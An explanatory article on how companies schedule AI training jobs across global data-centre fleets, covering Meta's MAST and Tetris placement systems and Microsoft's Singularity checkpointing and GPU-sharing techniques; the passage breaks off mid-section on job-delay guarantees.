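# Scheduling AI training across global data-centre fleets, and the concentration of compute in private firms

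## What does it mean to run many data centres as one cluster?

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips built for this work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators at once, and some models need a hundred thousand or more. Few sites can supply enough electricity for that many, so companies spread their accelerators across many data centres. Increasingly, these companies also manage all their accelerators as one pool, using software called a scheduler to decide what runs where. *Meta’s Hyperscale Infrastructure*, a paper by engineers at Meta, calls the goal "all global datacenters as a computer".

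How close a company can get to that goal depends on the cables between its machines and on how much data a training job has to send over them.

### From the chip to the fleet

A server holds several accelerators, and a rack holds several servers in a cabinet with its own network switch. A cluster joins many racks through a fast network. When Meta trained its language model Llama 3, each rack held two servers with eight GPUs apiece, and 192 racks made up a group of 3,072 GPUs, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Racks have since grown denser, and Microsoft fits up to 72 Nvidia GPUs into each one at its Fairwater sites, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025).

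A data centre building holds one or more clusters. A region is a group of data centres close enough to share a fast network, and a fleet is everything one company operates across all its regions. Meta has tens of regions with up to a million servers in each, including servers without accelerators.

Links get slower at each step outward from the GPU. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes a second with the others in its rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. For traffic that leaves the rack, Nvidia gives each GPU 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) a second. That is an eighteenth of the speed inside the rack, or a ninth if the rack figure adds up both directions of traffic and the network figure counts only one.

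Delay also grows with distance. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta network that joins more than 100,000 GPUs across neighbouring buildings. Compared with a message between two GPUs in the same rack, a message to another rack in the same zone (Meta's word for a cluster) takes 7 times as long, one to another zone 15 times, and one to another building 30 times. Each switch on the way adds a little delay, and longer cables add more. Better switches reduce the switching delay, but little can shorten the delay in the cable, because light in glass fibre covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond.

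Finally, machines share the long links. Engineers measure the resulting shortage of capacity as an oversubscription ratio. Meta's links between zones and between buildings have a ratio of 1:2.8, meaning the machines could together send 2.8 times what the link can carry. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of 1:8 or worse for regions more than 200 kilometres apart, with delays from a tenth of a millisecond to several milliseconds.

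### What a training job does

A training job is one run of a program that trains a model by adjusting numbers called weights. Engineers call each cycle of adjustment a step.

The step opens with the forward pass: the job feeds a batch of data through the model and measures how wrong the predictions are. In the backward pass it works back through the model's layers and computes, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved a little. The resulting list of slopes is the gradient. Different groups of accelerators have worked on different data, so their gradients differ, and they have to combine them before anyone can go on. Then every group makes the same small correction to its weights. In the simplest version,

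new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where g₁ to g_N are the gradients from the N groups and η is a small number that sets the size of the correction. All groups now hold identical weights again and the next step can begin. On the Meta cluster of about 100,000 GPUs that Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a step took about 20 seconds.

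Workers combine their gradients through an all-reduce, in which every worker contributes its numbers and receives the sum or average. One common method, which Salpekar and colleagues use between groups, arranges the workers in a ring. In a ring of four, each worker cuts its gradient into four equal portions. It sends one portion to its right-hand neighbour, which adds its own numbers for that portion and passes the sum along. After three rounds, each worker holds the total over all four workers for a different portion. Three more rounds pass these totals around the ring until every worker has all of them. Each worker has then sent six portions, or one and a half times the size of the gradient.

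A ring all-reduce across N workers takes 2(N − 1) rounds, and each worker sends a total of 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient. That total stays below twice the gradient's size however many workers join, but the number of rounds keeps growing. Each round takes at least as long as the transfer over the slowest link in the ring, so one slow connection between two buildings can delay every accelerator in both.

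A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once:

- Data parallelism gives each group of accelerators a copy of the model and different training data, then averages the results. It is the source of the gradient exchange just described.
- Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different accelerators, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line.
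- Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a single layer, so that several accelerators share one large multiplication and must trade partial results in the middle of it.
- Expert parallelism suits "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the experts. The experts sit on different accelerators and the data travels to them.

A training job can combine several kinds of parallelism, and multiplying their sizes gives the number of GPUs it uses. The largest version of Llama 3 trained for a time on 16,384 GPUs, arranged as 8 GPUs sharing each layer, 16 pipeline stages and 128 copies of the model (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). The hierarchy of links determines where each kind of parallelism goes. Tensor and expert parallelism need constant, fast exchange, so in the jobs that Li and colleagues describe, Meta keeps them inside one zone.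 Pipeline stages communicate across zones. Data parallelism runs between buildings, because the job can send the gradient for one layer while the backward pass is still computing another.

### Starting, saving and stopping jobs

Because its parts depend on this exchange, a job built for 64 accelerators usually cannot run on 63. If a scheduler allocates accelerators a few at a time, two jobs can each take half of the free ones and wait indefinitely for the other half. Schedulers avoid this by gang scheduling, which means starting all parts of a job together or not at all.

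Training jobs at this scale fail often. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. The standard protection is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state (its weights, the optimiser's records and its place in the data) from which it can resume. A crash then loses only the work done since the last save. Meta's job wrote a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes. If failures strike at random, a job that always fell back to its last checkpoint would reach the next one on only about one attempt in six. Meta's engineers avoided this by having the undamaged copies of the model keep training and send their current state directly to the group that had failed.

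Checkpoints also make preemption, which means stopping a running job so that a more important one can use its accelerators, less disruptive. The interrupted job saves its state and goes back into the queue, so it is delayed but keeps its progress.

### Allocation rate and utilisation

Allocation rate and utilisation are two different measures of how well a company uses its accelerators. The allocation rate is the share of available accelerator hours that the scheduler has assigned to jobs, while utilisation is the share of an accelerator's capacity that does useful arithmetic.

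Suppose a company has 1,000 accelerators, which provide 24,000 accelerator hours a day. If the scheduler assigns 23,520 of those hours to jobs, the allocation rate is 98%. If the jobs do useful arithmetic at 40% of the chips' peak speed, the day's output equals 9,408 hours at peak speed, or 39% of the theoretical maximum. The chips spent the rest of their assigned time waiting for data, memory or other chips.

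These numbers are realistic. In *MAST*, Choudhury, Wang and colleagues (2024) report an average allocation rate of 98% for Meta's GPU machines but warn that an allocated GPU may still be underused. Utilisation for the largest Llama 3 model was between 38% and 43%. Meta (2026) reported 20 to 25% for its advertising recommendation model, after doubling utilisation.

Companies do not always distinguish between how much of the time chips are occupied and how much of their peak arithmetic they deliver. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*, write that faster storage lets accelerators maintain "95% utilization or higher". Given the training figures above, that number is almost certainly the share of time the chips are occupied.

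Pooling mainly raises the allocation rate, by assigning jobs to chips that would otherwise be idle. It can even lower utilisation, because a job split between distant sites uses idle accelerators at both but may leave all of them waiting for data to travel between the sites.

### A queue in one region, idle chips in another

Suppose two regions, East and West, have 1,000 accelerators each, and users choose which region to run their jobs in. East has jobs that need 1,500 accelerators in total, and West has jobs that need 400. Jobs needing 500 accelerators therefore wait in East while 600 accelerators sit idle in West. Together the regions have enough accelerators for every job, but only 1,400 of the 2,000 are in use, an allocation rate of 70%. If the waiting jobs could run in West, 1,900 would be in use, and the rate would be 95%.

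Before Meta built MAST, a scheduler for all its regions, users picked regions by hand without a view of the whole fleet. Meta had bought hardware piecemeal over the years, so its GPUs were unevenly spread across regions. Moving waiting jobs between regions is difficult because a job needs its training data close by. Choudhury and colleagues put the bandwidth between Meta's regions at about a tenth of the bandwidth between data centres within a region, and copying a large dataset to another region takes hours.

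Earlier schedulers, such as Google's Borg, were not designed to run many data centres as one cluster. Borg managed the queue and machines of a single cluster, and a job queued there stayed in that cluster.

### Three senses of "one cluster"

Running many data centres "as one cluster" can mean three quite different things, and the example of East and West separates them.

The most modest is **choosing a region for each whole job**. Users submit jobs to one global queue, and the scheduler sends each job to a region that has both free accelerators and the right data. Meta's MAST works this way. In the example, West takes the waiting jobs, which need 500 accelerators, and still has 100 free. Each job runs entirely inside one region, so the long-distance links mostly carry training data, ideally well before any job needs it. Control over the software matters as much as the network. Meta owns all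 its applications and can move them freely, whereas a public cloud company has less freedom to move its customers' programs.

Now an urgent job arrives that needs 300 accelerators in East, which is full. The scheduler could preempt a running job and leave it in the queue. A more capable scheduler can **move or resize jobs while they run**. It transfers a job of 100 accelerators to the free space in West and shrinks another from 400 to 200, which frees the 300 accelerators, and neither job stops for long. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft scheduler designed to do this, which treats the fleet as a "single logical, shared cluster". The links between regions carry a job's saved state only when the job moves.

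Neither method helps with a job that needs 1,200 accelerators, because no region is that large. The job has to be **split over several sites**, which Li and colleagues call scale-across training when the parts lie in different buildings or regions. In the usual design, the gradient exchange then crosses the long-distance link in every step, about every 20 seconds, for weeks. Splitting a job strains the network far more than the other two methods do. Those methods can keep every chip in the fleet busy, but only splitting lets a company train a job larger than its biggest region allows.

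Company announcements often blur these meanings. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* presents the network between Fairwater sites as a means of "dynamic allocation of diverse AI workloads", which can be done without any job spanning two sites, and also as a way to run training jobs too large for one facility. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, was clearer in TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, where he described "running one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware". "Hardware" here need not mean accelerators, since Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* counts GPUs in the hundreds of thousands and ordinary processor cores in the millions.

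Vahdat and Lohmeyer write that Google's new network can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several, making "one seamless supercomputer". *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) also refers to more than a million chips in a single training cluster. Both posts do mean splitting a job across data centres, but they describe what the network and software can connect, and neither describes a training run of that size. Li and colleagues report jobs at Meta that ran across buildings and used about 100,000 GPUs.

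## How does a global scheduler choose where a job runs?

Meta's MAST is the best-documented scheduler that chooses a region for each whole job. When Choudhury and colleagues described it in 2024, it placed tens of thousands of jobs a day on roughly 100,000 GPUs in tens of regions. The median GPU job used 16 GPUs and 99% used 128 or fewer, but the largest, which trained language models, used tens of thousands.

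Suppose a team at Meta wants to train a recommendation model on 64 GPUs of a particular type, using a table of user activity. Helper programs on ordinary processors prepare the data and evaluate the model. They must start at the same time as the training program, and all of them must run in a region that holds the table. Meta lets analytics programs read some of their data from another region, but it requires training jobs to read all of theirs locally, because GPUs are too expensive to leave idle while data arrives.

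Copying the table only when the job arrives could delay the job by hours, so MAST uses a slow process to rearrange the data once a day, before jobs need it. A fast process then takes each job as it comes up and compares the regions that already hold its data.

### Placing the data in advance

Meta calls the slow process Tetris. Tetris manages a data warehouse that holds exabytes (millions of terabytes) of data in millions of tables. Each table has a home region, where its new data arrives, and may have copies in other regions that lag behind. Urgent jobs that retrain a model on fresh data have to run in the home region, while less urgent ones can use a copy.

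Training jobs share data, which makes home regions hard to choose. The median piece of a table serves three jobs, and the busiest 1% of pieces each serve about 45 or more, so moving a table can mean moving many jobs.

Tetris gives every possible assignment of tables to regions a cost, and looks for a low one:

cost = w₁R + w₂G + w₃S

R is the total size of the tables that jobs would have to read from another region, counting a table once for each job that reads it. G measures the mismatch between GPU demand and supply in each region, and S does the same for storage. Administrators set the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃.

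G is a weighted sum over all regions, GPU types and priority levels. Each of its terms has the form

(d − c)² × 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where d is the region's share of the company's total demand for that GPU, c is its share of the supply, and x is the amount by which demand in the region exceeds supply, or zero if it does not. The fraction on the right equals ½ in a region with GPUs to spare and rises towards 1 in an overloaded one. An overload therefore costs up to twice as much as a surplus of the same size. An earlier version of Tetris penalised both equally, but Meta found overloads more harmful because they keep jobs waiting.

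In the earlier example, East and West had 1,000 GPUs each, with demand for 1,500 in East and 400 in West. East has 79% of the demand and 50% of the supply, which adds 0.084 to G. West has an equal and opposite imbalance, which adds half as much, for a total of 0.126. If Tetris moves tables so that jobs needing 500 GPUs can run in West, the total drops to 0.0007. Tetris makes the move if this reduction outweighs any increase in R and S.

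Tetris also rejects any assignment that breaks one of three hard limits:

- The tables in each region must fit into its storage.
- Applications that share data with training jobs, such as analytics programs, must stay within their quotas of ordinary processors.
- A minimum amount of urgent training work, measured in GPU hours, must be able to run in the home region of its data on the right type of GPU.

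Tetris sets no hard limit on GPU demand, because Meta's teams consistently want more GPUs than the company has. If they wanted 3,000 GPUs in East and West together, every assignment would overload at least one region, and a program with a hard limit would have no solution. Tetris uses a penalty instead, so it can still compare the options. G is lowest when each region takes half the demand, and the fast process then decides which jobs wait. Yugong, a data-placement system at Alibaba, enforces hard limits, and Choudhury and colleagues conclude that it would never produce an answer at Meta.

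Finding the best assignment is impractical with so many tables, so Tetris improves the existing one step by step, a method known as hill climbing. For each table, it finds the best permitted region with all other tables left in place. It lists the tables that would benefit from a move and starts with the largest gain, recalculating before each move because earlier moves may have changed the result. It stops when the list is empty or the daily limit on network traffic is reached. The calculation takes about five hours on one machine. This method can miss improvements that require moving two tables together, but Meta's engineers like being able to see exactly why each table moved.

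A job sometimes cannot run in a table's home region, because it also needs a table with a different home or a type of GPU that the region lacks. Tetris then copies tables to a region where the job can run. It also copies the most popular tables widely, so that the jobs using them do not crowd into a few regions. The extra copies increase storage by 75 to 125%, and Tetris moves hundreds of petabytes between regions every day. Choudhury and colleagues consider the extra storage and traffic worthwhile, given the cost of GPUs.

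In return, the fast process could choose from at least two suitable regions for most jobs, and from four or more for about 40%. Over 30 days, roughly 30% of jobs ran in more than one region. Usually fewer than 0.1% of jobs had to wait for data, even though 70% were new and Tetris plans only for recurring jobs. New jobs benefit because teams reuse their tables, for example when an experiment varies a model already in use.

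### Ranking the queue

When the team submits its 64-GPU job, it joins a single queue for the whole company. MAST's global scheduler ranks this queue by priority and breaks ties with a score called credit.

A job's priority depends on its team's priority level and quota. Meta assigns the level by hand according to business needs. The quota is the largest number of GPUs and ordinary processors the team can use at once with that priority. Suppose our team has a quota of 200 GPUs, is already using 120, and has two 64-GPU jobs waiting. The first job brings the team's use to 184, within its quota, so it gets the team's normal priority. The second would bring the total to 248, over the quota, so that job gets the lowest priority. It can still run on GPUs that nobody else needs, but higher-priority jobs can preempt it.

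Credit favours jobs that have waited a long time and teams that have used little:

credit = a × min(age, cap) + f × (1 − u/U)

Here age is the time the job has waited, and cap is the most waiting time that counts. u is the team's average recent use of resources, U is the corresponding figure for all teams, and a and f are adjustable weights. With invented weights of a = 1 point per hour and f = 10 points, and a cap of 12 hours, a job that has waited 3 hours and comes from a team with u/U = 0.2 has 3 + 8 = 11 points. A job that has waited 6 hours and comes from a team with u/U = 0.6 has 6 + 4 = 10 points, so it goes second despite its longer wait, because its team has recently used more resources.

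Every job's rank depends on what other teams are doing, so the scheduler regularly recalculates the whole queue. With 6,000 to 10,000 jobs waiting, this takes about 34 seconds.

Other companies also combine quotas with preemption but handle spare capacity differently. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler for single clusters at the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Teams can borrow each other's unused quota until the owner reclaims it. Small jobs can run ahead of a large one that is waiting for enough free GPUs, but if the large job waits too long, the scheduler stops the small ones to make room. Without this rule, a steady stream of small jobs could block a large one indefinitely.

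The scheduler in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks all jobs strictly by importance and preempts or moves the less important ones. It gives main jobs only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and lets low-priority jobs use the other eight. When a server fails, the main job can take over one of these spares.

### Comparing the regions

Each region has its own scheduler, which repeatedly tries to place the highest-ranked job in the global queue. A region can't take the job if it lacks the job's data or the right type of GPU. If no region can take it, MAST starts copying the data and the job waits.

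Otherwise, each remaining regional scheduler works out a plan for the job and scores it, and the region with the highest score gets the job. Choudhury and colleagues call this an auction. Plans that use idle GPUs score highest. Plans that require preemption score higher if they stop fewer jobs, less important jobs and jobs that have been running longer. Favouring longer-running jobs for preemption makes a job that has just started less likely to be stopped again right away.

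Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a new job that needs 10 GPUs. The scheduler goes through the running jobs, starting with the least important, and finds three it could stop, which use 4, 5 and 12 GPUs. The first two would free only nine GPUs, so it adds the third, for a total of 21. It then sorts the three jobs again with the largest first and stops only the 12-GPU job, which frees enough on its own. The final sort reduces the number of interruptions, but it can mean stopping a somewhat more important job to spare two less important ones.

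The regional scheduler searches only some of the machines in the region. A separate program divides the machines into what Meta calls dynamic clusters, some for AI training and some for other work, and revises the division about every half hour. A dynamic cluster can grow or shrink as needs change. According to *Meta’s Hyperscale Infrastructure*, the machines in a cluster may be in different data centres within the same region.

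Keeping training separate from online services makes sense because the two fail differently. An online service can keep running after losing a tenth of its machines, so Meta spreads it over many power supplies. A training job has to stop if it loses any of its machines. If a power failure takes out a tenth of the machines, it is much better for 10 jobs out of 100 to fail completely than for all 100 to lose a tenth of their machines and stop. Meta therefore puts each training job on machines that are close together, which also speeds up communication between them.

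Once a region is chosen for the job, software called the cluster manager carries out the plan. It saves checkpoints of the jobs it has to stop, starts the new job, and replaces machines that fail. The median job takes two and a half minutes to set up, and the largest language models can take ten minutes or more. Choosing the machines takes even the slowest regional scheduler only 1.3 milliseconds per job, or 5.5 milliseconds if it has to plan a preemption.

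At the time of the paper, MAST could not spread a single training program over two clusters, even in the same region. Running jobs across several buildings, as Li and colleagues describe, required further engineering.

### Federation and exhaustive search

MAST plans quickly enough to compare every suitable region, an approach Choudhury and colleagues call exhaustive search. Earlier systems for many clusters, including Yugong, usually relied on federation. A central program sends each new job to the cluster that looks least busy, and the job then waits in that cluster's own queue. This works well for short analytics jobs, which arrive in large numbers and rarely need to preempt other jobs. Training jobs at Meta often run ten times as long, so a bad choice does more harm.

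Federation works especially poorly when every cluster is full. Suppose an urgent job arrives when low-priority experiments fill East and other urgent jobs fill West. If West has slightly less demand for its size, federation sends the job there, where it has to wait because it can't preempt anything. In MAST, East's scheduler finds experiments it can stop, so East wins the auction.

In a simulation, Meta's engineers replayed eight hours of recorded jobs, first with MAST's rules and then with a simple federation that sent each job to the region with the lowest ratio of demand to supply. Fewer than 1.3% of jobs missed their service targets at any time with MAST, while up to 50% of high-priority jobs missed them during busy hours with the federation.

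The gap is large, but the test covers only one eight-hour period, and each simulated job ran for as long as it had in reality, wherever it was placed. The federation tested was also very basic. A version that took account of which jobs could be preempted in each region might have done much better, but the test cannot measure how much.

Exhaustive search is still imperfect because MAST places one job at a time. It may put a job in East that would have fitted equally well in West, taking space needed by the next job, which can run only in East. A scheduler that considered both jobs together would avoid this mistake, but Choudhury and colleagues doubt that one could handle a fleet as large as Meta's.

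### How well it worked

When Meta's users still placed their tables by hand, high-priority jobs in the most overloaded region needed 2.63 times as many GPUs as the region had. After Meta automated data placement in 2022, the ratio fell to 0.98. The ratio also varied less between regions, with its standard deviation falling from 0.76 to 0.30.

This is mainly due to Tetris, since Choudhury and colleagues measured the effect of moving from manual to automatic data placement. Their comparison provides little evidence about the value of the auction. It is also a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes at Meta over the same period may have contributed. The ratio of 0.98 covers only high-priority jobs, and total demand for GPUs still exceeded supply.

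A later version of Tetris focused on large, important jobs. The share of high-priority GPU hours that could run in a location with both the data and the right GPUs rose from 78% to 96%.

The 98% allocation rate is harder to interpret. Choudhury and colleagues do not give a figure from before MAST, and a high rate is easier to reach when teams can submit as many low-priority experiments as they like to fill GPUs that would otherwise be free. The average job is preempted once, although the most important jobs may never be. Waiting times are better evidence of good scheduling, because jobs within their team's quota consistently started quickly, although waits for jobs over quota were sometimes erratic.

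A fleet can have most of its GPUs allocated to jobs while many of them are barely used. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses six months of records from a shared fleet at Alibaba, covering 155,410 accelerators and 81 departments. Departments reserved GPUs for busy periods and left many of them idle at night. Alibaba introduced a system that lends this idle capacity to cheaper jobs and takes it back on demand, and the allocation rate rose from 68% to 93%. Yet the GPUs that answered users' requests had a median compute utilisation of only 6%.

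The study also found that free GPUs are often unusable. They may be scattered over too many servers, lack enough CPUs beside them, or be too far apart on the network for a job that needs fast communication. Choosing the right region does not solve these problems. The study does not cover the training of Alibaba's largest models from scratch, because that runs on dedicated clusters. MAST, in contrast, scheduled Meta's largest training jobs.

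### What Meta has changed since

In @Scale's *Scheduler and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024), Meta engineers explained that they had given MAST a map of the network so that it could match the parts of a large job to faster and slower links. Meta (2025) said it was adapting MAST for training across distant data centres, which would remove the rule that a job stays in one region.

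Meta also complained that jobs were getting harder to move as its hardware became more varied. The company was adding five or six types of hardware a year, and software written for one type may need changes to run on another. This weakens the case for treating the fleet as one pool, since a free GPU in another region only helps if the job can run on it.

Meta has a separate system for running trained models. @Scale's *A Planet-Scale Computer via GSP* (2025) describes the Global Service Placer, which chooses regions for databases, AI models that serve users and other long-running services on more than half a million machines. Placement depends on both distance to users and the choice of chip. An engineer can specify, for example, that a model needs either one H100 or two older A100 GPUs to handle 100 requests a second, and the system picks whichever suits the available supply. The Global Service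 Placer complements MAST, which still handles training.

In the typical training job that Meta (2026) describes, the researcher picks a region, orders a copy of the data there and waits, sometimes for hours, before submitting the job. The 2024 paper gives the impression that Meta's researchers no longer have to think about regions, but the two accounts may concern different data. Tetris manages tables in the data warehouse, whereas the 2026 account covers datasets that researchers assemble themselves and keep in a general-purpose storage system.

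Meta's new solution fetches data while the job runs. The main copy stays in a global storage system on hard disks. The job requests the data it will need over the next few minutes, and the system copies that data to fast storage in the job's region and then to the GPU servers. The GPUs still read from nearby storage, as under MAST, but the data only has to arrive minutes before it is needed. Researchers can therefore use a dataset in any region without first copying all of it there.

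Starting a job before all its data has been copied causes occasional delays, so Meta continues to offer both methods. Copying everything in advance gives the best performance, which matters for a large job that runs for weeks or months. Most jobs are much smaller, and their owners prefer an occasional slowdown to waiting hours to begin.

### What cloud customers get

Customers who rent accelerators from a public cloud still mostly choose the region themselves, then upload their data and start their jobs there. If the region is full, they can wait or move both data and job to another one. Moving takes time, and cloud companies generally charge for transfers between regions.

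A cloud company could not offer MAST to its customers unchanged, because the customers own the data and programs. The company does not know which data a customer's next job will read, and the customer may have legal reasons for keeping that data in one country. Customers also pay for guaranteed capacity, which makes it harder to stop one customer's job to benefit another's.

The large cloud providers have instead concentrated on when customers can get accelerators. Amazon introduced Capacity Blocks in 2023, which let customers reserve GPUs for a fixed future period. Google's Dynamic Workload Scheduler, from the same year, can hold a request until enough accelerators are free or reserve them for a set date. Neither product places a customer's data and jobs across the whole fleet the way MAST does.

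Some of the obstacles are commercial and could disappear. In *AI Storage Without Limits*, CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, advertises storage that customers can reach from different regions and other clouds without transfer fees. The location of data would then limit the choice of region less. Even so, a customer entitled to a certain number of GPUs may be unable to start a job on them. CoreWeave's *Quota Isn't Enough* (2026) attributes this to free GPUs being scattered across racks, when a large job needs them close together.

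Software independent of the cloud companies can do part of the scheduler's work. SkyPilot, an open-source program from the University of California, Berkeley, searches several regions and clouds for available machines, compares prices and starts the job where it finds a suitable offer. It cannot preempt another customer's job to free up machines, and it has no access to a cloud company's internal queue.

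Researchers who use several public supercomputers face a similar problem, because each site schedules only its own machine. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes software that works around this across three sites. It regularly checks when each site would start a job of a given size, without submitting the job. The estimated waits tend to be too long, because they are calculated as if every queued job will use all the time it requested. The software shortens them based on how long past jobs actually took, then uses them to plan where to submit work.

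An organisation that owns all its sites has an easier task, and a small one may have an advantage over Meta. Choudhury and colleagues point out that with only a few regions, a single scheduler could manage the queue and every machine directly, which would let it consider several jobs together. If the organisation can also afford to store a copy of all its data in each region, it does not need a system like Tetris.

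## How can a running job be paused, moved or resized?

MAST picks a region for each job before it starts. If more important work later needs the same GPUs, MAST stops the job and returns it to the queue. It would often be better to move the job to free GPUs elsewhere or let it continue on fewer GPUs. But a training program normally needs its own code to save its state and resume, and according to Shukla and colleagues, most programs in 2022 had none.

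Microsoft's scheduler, Singularity, can pause a running job, copy it to other GPUs and resume it at the exact instruction where it stopped. It does this from outside the program, without any change to the user's code, which engineers call transparent checkpointing. The job doesn't have to repeat its start-up and all the work since the last save, as it would if it restarted from an ordinary checkpoint.

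### Separating the program from its GPU

The open-source tool CRIU can save an ordinary Linux program's memory and its position in the code to a file, and later recreate the program from that file. In 2022 this did not work for programs that use a GPU, because their memory contains references to a specific chip that don't work on another.

Singularity therefore places a second program, the device proxy, between the training program and each GPU. Singularity intercepts the training program's GPU requests and sends them to the proxy, which passes them to the GPU. Only the proxy communicates with the GPU directly, so CRIU can save the training program like any other. Singularity starts a new proxy at the destination instead of saving the old one.

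The training program's memory still holds two kinds of reference that have to remain valid after the move:

- **Addresses in GPU memory.** The proxy claims almost all of the GPU's memory when it starts and always places it at the same addresses, so the old addresses still work.
- **Handles**, which are reference numbers for things such as queues of GPU work. The proxy gives the program made-up numbers and keeps a list of the real ones. It also logs every request that creates such an object. The new proxy repeats those requests and matches the made-up numbers to the new objects.

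A training job makes a great many requests, and each one now passes through a second program, which adds a delay. To keep the delay small, the two programs communicate through shared memory, and the training program continues without waiting for most replies. It may therefore receive an error slightly late, but such errors are rare and would crash it anyway.

### Stopping every worker at the same point

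The snapshots of a job's workers must be consistent with each other. If worker A stops after the tenth all-reduce when worker B has already started the eleventh, B will wait forever for A's numbers. Singularity also cannot save a message in transit, because it works from outside the communication library and does not capture the library's internal state. It therefore has to take the snapshots when all workers have completed the same all-reduces and no messages are in flight.

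It does this with a procedure called a barrier. Before each all-reduce of gradients, the workers perform a tiny extra all-reduce that sums two numbers, "need" and "ack", across all workers. A worker sets need to 1 if it has received an order to stop, and sets ack to 1 once it detects that some worker has received one. During normal training both totals are zero, and the extra all-reduce runs in the background.

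Suppose a job has four workers and the stop order reaches worker C. At the next extra all-reduce, the total for `need` is 1. Each worker that receives this total enters a second phase and sets its `ack` to 1. In this phase, it waits for every all-reduce to finish before continuing. The workers may not all receive the total at the same time, because they have been running ahead of the results, so the total for `ack` may be only 2 or 3 at first. When it reaches 4, all the workers have entered the second phase, and they stop there. The procedure takes at most two training steps.

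Microsoft sends the stop orders through extra all-reduces because these use a connection that the job already depends on. A separate channel might fail and make the job fail too.

Jobs with pipeline or tensor parallelism exchange other messages throughout each step, so Singularity performs the extra all-reduce only once per step, at the end, when all those messages have arrived. Waiting for the end of a step can take a few seconds with a large model, but it makes the snapshot smaller because by then the job has discarded the temporary results of the forward pass.

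### Saving and restoring the job

Once the workers have stopped, Singularity moves the job as follows:

1. CRIU saves each worker's program, and the proxies copy out the parts of GPU memory that are in use.
2. Singularity uploads everything to remote storage, along with any local files the job has changed.
3. At the destination, CRIU recreates the workers. New proxies repeat the logged requests and copy the data back to the same GPU addresses.
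4. The workers find each other's new network locations and continue from the barrier.

With data parallelism, many workers hold identical weights, so uploading every copy would be wasteful. Before uploading a block of GPU memory, a worker computes a checksum, a short number derived from the contents, and skips the block if another worker has already uploaded one with the same checksum. For an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, the GPU part of the snapshot came to 162 gigabytes, compared with 274 gigabytes for the program's own checkpoint. The workers' programs added 13 gigabytes to the first snapshot and 0.2 gigabytes to later ones, which save only the changes.

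Hardware failures give no warning, so Singularity also takes snapshots at regular intervals that the user chooses, for example every 30 minutes.

### Running four workers on one GPU

Most elastic training software, which resizes running jobs, restarts the job from a checkpoint with a different number of workers. This can change the training. If each worker processes the same amount of data as before, halving the number of workers halves the data in each step, and the user may have to adjust how much each step changes the model (the learning rate). Singularity avoids this problem by keeping the number of workers fixed and changing only the number of GPUs they run on.

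Take a job with four workers, A to D, each with its own GPU and its own copy of the model. The scheduler needs three of the GPUs for something else. Singularity stops the workers at a barrier, takes snapshots of B, C and D, and restores them on A's GPU. All four workers now share one device proxy, which lets them take turns:

1. A runs the forward and backward passes on its own data and produces the gradient g₁, which the proxy stores. When A reaches the point where it needs the combined gradient, the proxy switches to B.
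2. B, C and D do the same with their data, and the proxy adds their gradients to the stored one. After D's turn, it holds g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄.
3. One worker uses the average, (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 4, to update the weights, and the next step begins.

This is the same average the workers would have computed on four GPUs, so the job makes the same corrections, but each step takes about four times as long. If a job instead shrinks from eight GPUs to two, each GPU adds up the gradients of its four workers, and the two GPUs then combine their totals in an ordinary all-reduce.

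Limited GPU memory makes it slow to switch between workers on the same GPU. Each V100 GPU that Microsoft used has 32 gigabytes of memory, and one worker of a large model can fill nearly all of it. Moving one worker's data out to the server's main memory and another's in would take two to four seconds, while a whole training step may take only a few hundred milliseconds.

Singularity's solution is called replica splicing. At the end of a step, all data-parallel workers have made the same update, so they have identical weights and optimiser state (the records of past gradients that help determine the next correction). They have also discarded the temporary results of the forward pass. One copy of the weights and optimiser state can therefore serve all four workers. If one copy takes up 20 gigabytes, sharing it reduces the total from 80 gigabytes to 20.

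For this to work, all four workers have to use the same addresses for the shared data. The proxy puts long-lived data at one end of GPU memory and temporary data at the other, so differences in the temporary data do not change the addresses of the weights. If all four workers updated the shared copy, it would receive the same correction four times, so the proxy lets one worker make the update and skips those operations for the other three.

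Skipping updates is safe only if all four would have been identical. Singularity tests this on the job's first step and periodically afterwards. It lets every worker make its own update, with the slow copying this requires, and compares the checksums of everything that changed. If the checksums differ, it stops skipping updates for that job, which keeps the results correct but may make sharing a GPU too slow to be worthwhile.

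Replica splicing also limits how far a job can shrink, because only workers that hold the same part of the model can share a GPU this way. A job with four pipeline stages and two copies of the model normally uses eight GPUs. It can shrink to four but no further, because workers for different stages have different weights. A job also cannot use more GPUs than it has workers.

### How much delay a job can tolerate

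A user whose job may shrink or stop at any time will want some assurance about when it will finish. Singularity's guarantee uses a measure called the GPU time fraction:

GPU time fraction = T_ideal / T_real

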